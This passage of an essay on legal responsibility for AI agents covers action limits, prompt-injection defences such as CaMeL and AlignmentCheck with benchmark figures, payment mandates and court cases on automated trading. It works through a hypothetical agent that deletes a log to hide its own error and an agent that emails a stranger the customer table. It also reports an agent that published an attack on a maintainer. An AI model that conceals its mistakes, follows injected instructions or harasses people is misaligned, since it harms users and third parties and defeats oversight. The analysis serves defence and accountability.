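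The law can also presume intent. In American tort law, if someone acts knowing that a result is substantially certain, courts treat them as if they had wanted it. Ayres and Balkin would go further with AI programs and presume that they intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. If the disk-cleaning agent had read the log and then deleted it, a court would presume that it meant to destroy the entry about the customer table, even if its only aim was to free up space. English criminal law gave up a similar presumption about people, but a mistaken finding of intent does less harm when the only penalty is that the company has to pay. But a presumption of intent doesn't help the administrator decide whether to keep using the agent, so the administrator would still have to find out whether it was hiding its error.

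### Limits on the action itself

Engineers can also focus on conduct by limiting what an agent can do before any harm occurs. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), an August briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, explains why such limits matter. Some agents will sign their requests, and services can check the signatures. Others will work through the customer's own browser or app, so the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals it would get from the customer. Bot detection may sometimes spot these agents, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised them. Even a valid login shows only that whoever is clicking controls the account.

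Loosemore therefore recommends checking evidence of origin where it exists and adding safeguards to any action that matters, such as a spending cap, asking the customer to confirm again, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. A service can apply all of these without knowing whether it is dealing with a person or an agent.

How well these safeguards work depends on their details. A cap of 100 francs on each payment wouldn't have protected Heyneman from an agent that made 240 payments, so the service also needs a cap on the total. The "are you sure?" prompt has to reach the customer by a route the agent doesn't control, because an agent operating the customer's browser could click "yes" itself. The receipt should go to the customer too, so they can challenge anything they didn't want.

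In the running example, the file service could keep deleted files in a holding area for 30 days. The administrator could then recover the log, whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. A deletion limit of 50 gigabytes per job would still have allowed the agent to delete the 40-gigabyte log, but it would have stopped an apparently well-meaning agent from deleting Guillemot's 700 gigabytes.

Frequent requests for approval make people careless, so the service should save them for important steps. Yao would require confirmation before an agent does anything that is irreversible, financially significant or legally consequential, or that affects third parties. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask before running certain commands, but Yao points out that these checks address technical risks, and that an agent also needs to stop before committing its user to a large payment or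 publishing claims about someone. In Yao's view, users who knowingly switch an agent to autonomous mode should bear more of the blame if it goes wrong, but their choice doesn't make it acceptable for the agent to defame people.

Early payment schemes offer some evidence that this combination of signed instructions, tight limits and records can work. Loosemore doesn't know whether it will suit benefits, health or housing. A payment has an amount and a recipient, which a rule can easily check, but it is harder to say what would replace a spending cap for a housing complaint. Limits on single actions also don't help when the problem is the number of actions. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People sent those objections with AI's help, and each one may have been proper.

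### An attack that no limit caught

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario ultimately doesn't matter, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce, hard to trace and effective. This argument for judging conduct is persuasive here because the post was just as harmful in all three scenarios.

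But it is hard to think of a simple limit that would have stopped the attack. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and publishing an attack takes the same commands as publishing notes on a bug. Requiring approval for every post would have worked only if the operator had read the posts, and this operator usually answered the agent's messages about comments with "you respond, dont ask me". Otherwise, a filter would have had to recognise the post as an attack. The attack was also hard to undo. The agent later published an apology but left the attack up, and deleting it would not have made people forget it.

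Limits can work on anonymous agents, but someone would also have to pay for the harm, and a claim for compensation needs a defendant. The operator came forward anonymously and had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. California's Civil Code section 1714.46 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. But Shambaugh would first need to know whom to sue, and finding out takes the kind of record that the case for provenance relies on.

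An identified defendant may still owe nothing under a particular law. The European Union's directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or the deletion of a company's log. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

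Purely financial losses like Heyneman's fall outside the directive too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves. If a liable company is insolvent, or the directive makes nobody liable, member states may compensate victims of defective products through special schemes, preferably without public money.

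The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring the rules back.

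Better liability rules would still mostly apply after harm has occurred, and some harms could cost more than any company can pay. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that frontier AI urgently needs preventive regulation, with government bodies or neutral experts given the power to investigate and reduce its risks.

### What is reasonable for an agent?

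One old case suggests that an agent can be held to the standard of a reasonable person, even though it's odd to apply that standard to something that isn't a person. In the 1830s, a man whose haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's property pleaded that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen the fire, but the court held him to the ordinary standard anyway. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't excuse its agent by saying that language models are prone to strange mistakes.

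However, the ordinary human standard may be the wrong one. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that it is too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing an AI only with other AIs is often impossible, since there may be too few of them. Diamantis would compare it with people and AIs together. An AI would count as negligent if its rate of causing injury, r, satisfied

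r > (Iₕ + Iₐ) / (Nₕ + Nₐ)

where Iₕ and Iₐ are the numbers of injuries that humans and AIs cause in some activity, and Nₕ and Nₐ measure how much of it each group does. The standard was designed for things like accidents per mile driven, but it could apply to clean-ups of disks. Suppose people wrongly delete an important file in 20 of 10,000 clean-ups, and agents do so in 5 of 10,000. The combined rate is 25 in 20,000, or 12.5 per 10,000. An agent with a rate of 15 would be negligent although it did better than people. If agents took over more of the work and did 90,000 clean-ups at the same rate, the threshold would fall to 6.5.

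This is precise, but it works best for common accidents that somebody notices. An agent that hid its mistakes would have a misleadingly low rate, and there was no established rate for attacks like the one on Shambaugh. Rane also argues that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number, because people can anticipate and work around mistakes a reasonable person might make. *Governing AI Agents* warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones might discourage the richest developers from building them, leaving the work to companies that would do it less safely.

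Foreseeability is another difficulty, since people usually aren't negligent if they couldn't have foreseen the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, many of which its user couldn't predict. The paper predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the risks become better known.

Courts don't always require that a person could have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), which Rane discusses, a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline there, even if nobody could have foreseen the rat. *Foreseeing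 the Unforeseeable* argues against excusing AI developers just because the harm happened in a new or obscure way. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty to take care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide fault between a user and a developer.

Ayres and Balkin avoid much of the difficulty by asking whether the people behind the AI acted reasonably. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to someone, they would treat it as a possibly defective product rather than compare it with a careless journalist. They would ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered its output, kept it up to date and warned users. Juries already answer similar questions about other products. An article in Lawfare adds that legislatures can settle some of these questions in advance, as they do with traffic laws, where breaking the rule itself proves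 a lack of care. A legislature could likewise require a spending cap on any agent that makes payments.

Judging conduct can still raise questions about the agent's aim. Yao considers looking for intent inside a neural network a dead end, but still distinguishes an agent that chose a bad way to reach the user's goal from one that substituted its own goal. In the second case, the user isn't liable and the developer is strictly liable. Yao would tell the cases apart by checking the log for a chain of steps from the user's goal to the harm. But an agent that deleted the 40-gigabyte file to hide its error could leave the same chain as an honest one: free some space, find the large files, delete the largest. Yao's test would then wrongly treat it as an agent that chose a bad way to reach the user's goal.

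A company's duty of care also depends on what it knows about its agent. If tests had shown that the disk-cleaning agent sometimes deleted evidence of its own mistakes, the company would have been careless to give it access to the logs without a backup. If the tests had shown only that the agent sometimes picked the wrong file, a limit on file types might have been enough.

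## When an authorised agent has been hijacked

The administrator's request, an email, a web page and the contents of a log all reach an agent's language model as text, and the model has to work out which text to obey. Prompt injections exploit this by hiding a stranger's instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its principal had given them.

Suppose the administrator tells an agent, "Summarise the latest email about our backup contract and send the summary to Dana." The agent has permission to read the company's mail, search its customer database and send messages. A stranger has sent the company an email with "backup contract" in the subject line and a request in the body to send the customer table to an outside address. The agent sends the table to that address.

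Every check on the agent's delegation token would still pass, because the administrator granted these permissions and the agent's software signs whatever request the model produces. The signature shows which agent made the request, but not whose idea it was.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace one version of this problem to detail lost between systems. In their example, a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that specifies only that the agent may send mail. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. A narrower credential would have protected the customer table, but only if somebody had worked out beforehand which recipients the job would need.

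An agent with good aims can also be hijacked. If it sends the table because it mistakes the stranger's request for the administrator's, it is still trying to do what the administrator wants, so it still counts as aligned on Christiano's definition. Defences based on intent therefore check whether the agent's actions still serve the goal the user gave it, which is a narrower test than whether the agent means well.

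### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an earlier version of the problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler would also write debugging information to any file a user named, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output destroyed the billing information.

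The compiler had authority from both the company and the user. It was supposed to use the company's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it "had no way of expressing these intents", so Hardy calls it a confused deputy. Nothing was wrong with the compiler's identity, and the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

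Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to specify which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Users who aren't allowed to write to the billing file have no capability for that file, so they can't give one to the compiler.

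The security company Semgrep recommends capabilities for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). Capabilities would protect the customer table if the administrator gave the agent a capability for messaging Dana and no others. But a hijacked agent is more deeply confused than the compiler, which used the wrong authority for a job it was meant to do. The agent takes on a new job from a stranger and can use every capability it holds to carry it out.

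### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a privileged language model plans the job without seeing untrusted data, and a second, quarantined model reads that data but can't use any tools.

For the administrator's request, the privileged model sees only the request itself and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the email:

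```
email   = find_latest_email("backup contract")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", email)
address = company_directory("Dana")
send_email(address, summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program and attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control. Here the labels might be:

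| Value | Came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Outside sender | Company staff |
| `summary` | Outside sender, through the quarantined model | Company staff |
| `address` | Company directory | Company staff |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Suppose the email policy requires that the recipient's address come from the user or the company directory, and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. Dana passes both tests, so the summary goes out.

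The stranger's instruction cannot open the customer table, because the privileged model never reads the instruction and the program has no line that opens the table. The quarantined model does read the instruction and may be completely hijacked, but it can only return a strange summary.

The policy matters more if the administrator asks the agent to send the summary "to the address in the email". The plan then has to take the recipient from the email, so the stranger can choose who receives the message. The label on the address shows that it came from outside, so the interpreter blocks the call. It would also block the call if the email were genuine, unless the policy made an exception or somebody approved the call.

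Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning the agent's tool calls can only follow a plan fixed by trusted information. Outside data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan says to copy in the finance director when the email mentions a price rise, a stranger can get the director copied in by mentioning one. The stranger can also influence the summary. If the email falsely claims that the supplier has changed its bank account, CaMeL may repeat the claim to Dana, who might trust it more because it came from the administrator's agent.

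### Checking whether the agent still serves the user

AlignmentCheck takes the other approach, using a second language model to read the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) for signs that it has stopped pursuing the user's goal. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source defences that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues released at Meta and describe in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the work, the second model is Llama 4 Maverick, and it compares the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the objective in the user's first prompt. If they diverge from that objective, LlamaFirewall stops the agent.

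With this defence, the administrator's agent can read the email itself and plan as it goes. Suppose the agent writes, "The supplier needs the customer table before we can renew, so I'll send that first." AlignmentCheck compares this with the request to summarise an email for Dana and should conclude that sending the table doesn't serve that request. AlignmentCheck works without a label on the email or a policy about customer data.

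AlignmentCheck detected 83% of the attacks in a private set and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases. Those false alarms would be a problem if attacks were rare. At the same rates, if 10 of a company's 10,000 jobs contained an attack, AlignmentCheck would catch about 8 of the attacks and stop about 250 honest jobs. Chennabasappa and colleagues themselves called it "still experimental".

An earlier paper, *The Task Shield* (2024), also checks whether instructions and actions contribute to the user's goals. Zhou and Zhang point out that this tests relevance, not permission. An agent might reasonably think that sending the customer table to an outside analyst would improve its report, even though nobody had authorised that.

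*AttriGuard* (2026) tests the agent's reasons without relying on what the agent writes. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns that step with the outside text rewritten to make it less able to instruct the agent. It allows the call if the agent still makes roughly the same one, and otherwise blocks it as the probable result of an injection. This resembles the counterfactual tests of intent described earlier, but it varies the influence of the outside text instead of fixing an outcome. In the email example, the agent would still message Dana in the rerun, but it would have no reason to send the customer table.

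### Security, completed tasks and cost

Most of these systems have been tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks cover areas such as email, banking, Slack messages and travel bookings.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested their system, ToolFence, alongside CaMeL and AttriGuard. ToolFence turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions that also specifies where each sensitive detail, such as a payee, must come from. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list. If a call isn't covered, a separate language model decides whether the user's request requires it.

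The table shows their results with Qwen3-max, then LlamaFirewall's results with a different set of models. LlamaFirewall's figures for completed tasks come from Vaughan (2026), *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*.

| Defence on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-max) | 21.2% | 66.3% | 6.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% | 81.7 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 61.2% | – |
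| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% | 10.3 seconds |
| None (LlamaFirewall's test) | 17.6% | 47.7% | – |
| LlamaFirewall | 1.75% | 42.7% | – |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise have done and took 13 times as long. LlamaFirewall let a few attacks through, but the share of tasks completed fell by only 5 percentage points. These results don't cleanly compare provenance with intent, because the models differ and LlamaFirewall also includes a filter for malicious prompts and a scanner for insecure code.

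Li, Cao and Xiao also used Agent Security Bench, which gives a fairer comparison. They included a language model that checked every proposed action against the user's request. This check is similar to AlignmentCheck, but it doesn't audit the agent's reasoning. All the results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and the completed tasks are those the agent finished while under attack.

| Defence on Agent Security Bench | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Time compared with no defence |
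|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1× |
| CaMeL | 12.1% | 36.2% | – |
| Judge of every action | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |

The judge did better than CaMeL on both security and completed tasks here, so tracking origins isn't always the safer choice. Li, Cao and Xiao also tested ToolFence with parts removed. Without the checks on sensitive details, 24.0% of attacks succeeded instead of 5.1%. Without the model that reviews missing permissions, attacks were no more successful, but completed tasks fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. In this system, provenance supplied most of the security, and judging what the user's goal required helped the agent complete more tasks.

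CaMeL's weakness is most obvious when an agent can't plan a job in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and also include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. With CaMeL, none of the four main models they tested completed any of the tasks. No attack succeeded either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

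Some newer models are harder to hijack and lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving every agent CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

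So the best models seem to need CaMeL less and lose less by using it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the test's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5. They also warn that in large-scale testing, adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to the defence, have broken every frontier model tested.

*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) supports that warning. A recent model with no defence resisted all the older attacks selected for the test, but 17.5% of newly written ones succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from what the agent reads, let 7.5% through but kept task completion at 90%. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of only about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor.

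When a company chooses a defence, the damage one successful attack could do matters more than the average score. An agent that can make large payments should probably have strict checks on where each payee came from, even if it often has to stop and ask. For an agent that books restaurants, failing half its tasks would be worse than making an occasional bad booking.

### When labels are wrong or beside the point

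A label protects the user only while it stays attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

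The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted data. But that label was lost when the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the outsider, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

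Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In their tests, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL.

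Labels can also be wrong within a single agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not when the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged. A program could therefore clear a flag if a customer's balance is low and leave it unchanged if the balance is high. If the balance is high, the flag is still labelled public, so the program can send an email that depends on the flag and reveal the high balance. The label would be wrong in any such program, although a stranger would struggle to make CaMeL's planner write one, because the planner never reads the stranger's text.

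Garby and colleagues built an agent on a system whose label tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. The agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results reflect neither that drop in completed tasks nor the protection that checking the recipient's address gave in the email example.

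In other cases the labels are accurate but don't help. In ToolFence's tests of its permission rules, the software accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised actions, all from one task. The user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Because the number came from the user, no check on its origin could have caught the fraud.

The agent that deleted the 40-gigabyte log presents a similar difficulty because no outsider was involved. CaMeL might have helped if the agent had learned about its error only by reading the log, since CaMeL's privileged model would have planned the clean-up without seeing the log's contents. But if that model remembered the error from an earlier job, it could write a plan that deleted logs from that day, and the interpreter would trust the plan because it was based only on the administrator's request. CaMeL tracks how outside data affects a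 plan, but it assumes that the model writing the plan acts in the user's interest.

### When the judge is wrong

AlignmentCheck could catch that agent if the agent wrote down its real reason for deleting the log, but not if it wrote only "largest file, delete". The check depends on how closely an agent's written reasoning matches its actual reasons for acting, which researchers have tested separately.

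Attackers can also try to mislead the judge. AlignmentCheck is a language model and reads reasoning that the attacker's text has already influenced, so it may accept a harmful action that the reasoning presents as a normal part of the job. *The Task Shield* acknowledges that its judge is vulnerable to adaptive attacks and may work less well with weaker models. A rule that compares two account numbers doesn't have this problem, because persuasive text doesn't affect the comparison.

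Attacks that unfold over many steps are hard for both approaches to stop. AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, spreads the attacker's material over several records so that the harmful step looks like a natural part of the work. In Li, Cao and Xiao's tests with Qwen3-max, these attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time with no defence, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with ToolFence. Some attacks got past ToolFence because its reviewing model approved permissions that were too broad.

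A judge also needs a clear goal to compare the agent's actions with. "Send the summary to Dana" rules out sending the customer table to a stranger, but "Sort out the backup contract" might not, if the supplier could plausibly need customer data to quote a price. A judge given a vague request may therefore let too much through. Vague requests also cause problems for CaMeL, whose planner is likely to leave out steps that the job turns out to need, so the agent gets stuck.

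After an attack, investigators can combine evidence of provenance and intent. *AgentTracer* (2026) builds a graph of what an agent read, decided and did, and marks the steps that don't fit the user's intent. It attributes the harmful action to a prompt injection only if a path of such steps leads to it from an outside source. In 100 logs with no attacks, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%.

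It also marked 25 other steps in those logs, and people who reviewed them agreed that the agent had departed from what the user wanted, though nobody had hijacked it. An investigator who looked only for a stranger's instructions would have found nothing to explain those steps.

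## Whose intent counts: the user's, the programmer's or the agent's

AgentTracer marked steps that didn't fit the user's intent, which may differ from the agent's. Agent protocols often use "intent" similarly, to mean what the principal wanted, or at least what the principal signed. Courts dealing with automated trading have instead asked what the people behind the program knew and wanted. A finding about intent is therefore of little use until it's clear whose intent it concerns.

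### Buying a drive with a signed mandate

A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the agent captured an "intent mandate" when the user asked for an item, and a cart mandate and a payment mandate followed. *Agents of Commerce* explains that the intent mandate set rules such as price limits, timing and the item's attributes.

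The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for paying for it, but no intent mandate. Each mandate can be open, setting limits on a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase. The specification still describes the limits as a way to check that a purchase matches the user's intent.

Suppose the administrator tells a shopping agent, "Get us a decent external drive for backups, nothing too expensive," and goes into a meeting. The agent turns this request into limits: at least 4 terabytes, delivery by Friday, and a price of at most $150. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should choose these limits.

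The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the agent passes the limits to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model. The administrator reads the limits there and signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the job allows.

When the agent finds a drive, the merchant sends it a signed checkout with the item, price and terms. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate, tied to that checkout by a hash. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, also requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the merchant's full terms and signature, so neither side can change the terms later.

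The company that supplies the administrator's payment details checks the payment against the signed limits before releasing a credential for it. The merchant then checks the purchase. If x is the checkout that the merchant sent, h is the hash in the mandate and c₁ to cₙ are the limits on the purchase, the merchant should complete the sale only if the signatures are valid and

H(x) = h, and c₁(x), …, cₙ(x) are all true

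The matching hash shows that the agent approved this exact checkout, and the limits show that the administrator had allowed purchases like it. Ordinary code must make these checks even if the merchant uses an agent to talk to customers.

Now suppose the agent finds an offer that the administrator hadn't thought about:

| What the administrator signed | What the merchant offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
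| External drive, at least 4 terabytes | External drive, 8 terabytes | Passes |
| At most $150 | $139 | Passes |
| Delivery by Friday | Delivery on Thursday | Passes |
| Nothing about condition or returns | Refurbished, no returns | No check |

The sale of the used drive goes through because nobody wrote down that the administrator would never put backups on one. A new 8-terabyte drive at $151 would have been rejected, although the administrator would gladly have paid the extra dollar. The limits define which purchases are acceptable, but the mandates don't show why the agent picked this one. It may have been looking for the most storage for the money, or it may have followed an instruction hidden in the product page.

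If the administrator complains, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to show what the user and each company saw. AP2 leaves the details of resolving the dispute to others. The merchant could prove that it had kept to the signed limits. To argue that the agent had misread "decent", the administrator would need a record of both the original request and the limits the agent drew from it.

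The administrator could avoid the problem by approving the final checkout in person. The protocol has a mode for this, and the administrator would probably have noticed the word "refurbished". But they would then have to be available whenever the agent found something.

A compromise is to ask for approval only in unusual cases. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose letting an agent pay by itself within its limits. A person would have to approve the exact transaction if it involved, for instance, a new payee, a larger amount or an irreversible payment. Their record of an agent's authority also includes the permitted purpose. But purpose is harder for software to check, and buying a refurbished drive from the usual supplier wouldn't trigger a request for approval.

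### An intent chain without aims

An IETF draft by engineers at JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefonica and Aryaka uses "intent" in yet another sense. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of how content passes through a system. The March version expired in September.

They imagine an agent that produces a harmful instruction, perhaps because of a prompt injection. A safety filter misses the instruction, and a second agent acts on it. The first agent's operator then denies that the agent produced it and blames the filter.

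To settle such disputes, every agent and filter signs an entry containing a hash of what it received and a hash of what it produced. The output hash in each entry must equal the input hash in the next, so a mismatch shows that somebody changed the content in between without recording it. The access token that travels with the job carries only one hash, which depends on all the entries. For three entries with hashes d₁, d₂ and d₃, it is

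root = H(H(d₁, d₂), d₃)

As with a hash-chained log, an investigator can recompute this root to detect changes to the entries.

No field in an entry records what an agent was trying to do. In the case of the drive, the chain could prove that the agent received a certain product page and then produced an order. If someone had kept a copy of the page, an investigator could check it for hidden instructions, but the chain wouldn't show whether the agent had followed them.

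The entries for rule-based filters come closest to including a reason. In one of Krishnan and colleagues' examples, a filter lowers a priority setting from "critical" to "medium", and the entry records that the original value was out of bounds. An investigator can verify this by running the same rule on the same input. The draft includes no such check for a model's output, because it assumes that nobody can reproduce that output from the input alone. The main court decisions about the intent behind automated trades concerned programs that, like the filter, followed rules somebody had written.

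### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades that two companies' software made overnight without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, posting buy and sell orders so that other users had somebody to trade with. It based its prices on those at other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. No warning appeared because the alert for such failures was off.

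Over the next six days, the old orders dwindled to a few. On 19 April, the exchange's software used those few to calculate that two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, might be unable to repay Ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best price available.

By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed its program almost alone. The program normally worked from the 20 best orders on the exchange, but it couldn't run on an empty list, so Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for 1 Ether. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 Bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

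Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and when.

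Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code. The majority extended that period to the moment of the trades, because otherwise someone could learn of a mistake after writing the code and profit by leaving the program running.

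They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Knowing about the type of mistake was enough, even if he hadn't foreseen the precise one.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and that he chose it mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen also changed the program's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error, but the judge accepted that he didn't know about the error.

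At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine said this showed he knew there had been a mistake. The majority answered that the email came too late to count, and that somebody who had planned to exploit such a mistake would be unlikely to have reacted that way. They also found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

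Lord Mance dissented. He thought the majority's approach required almost impossible proof, since Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen foresaw these particular trades or that every conceivable trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought the answer was clear, because Boonen had recognised a breakdown as soon as he looked into them. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He would have allowed the trades to be reversed, because nobody had suggested that this would do any harm beyond depriving B2C2 of a windfall.

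The majority thought it "wholly artificial" to imagine people reviewing the terms when both sides had chosen to trade without review. The majority's approach gives traders certainty, and an exchange can write its own rule for cancelling absurd trades. Quoine had published a statement that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the statement wasn't part of the contract. Lord Mance's test seems fairer to the two customers, who had no part in the password error.

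### A program designed to cancel

Boonen designed B2C2's program and helped run the company that used it, so the court didn't have to choose between the programmer's intent and the user's. In the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the programmer and the user were different people. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs from the designer Jeremiah Park. Prosecutors accused Coscia of spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades on it. He was the first trader convicted under the American law against spoofing, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017).

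The offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, so a cancelled order is weak evidence by itself. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, most of them legally.

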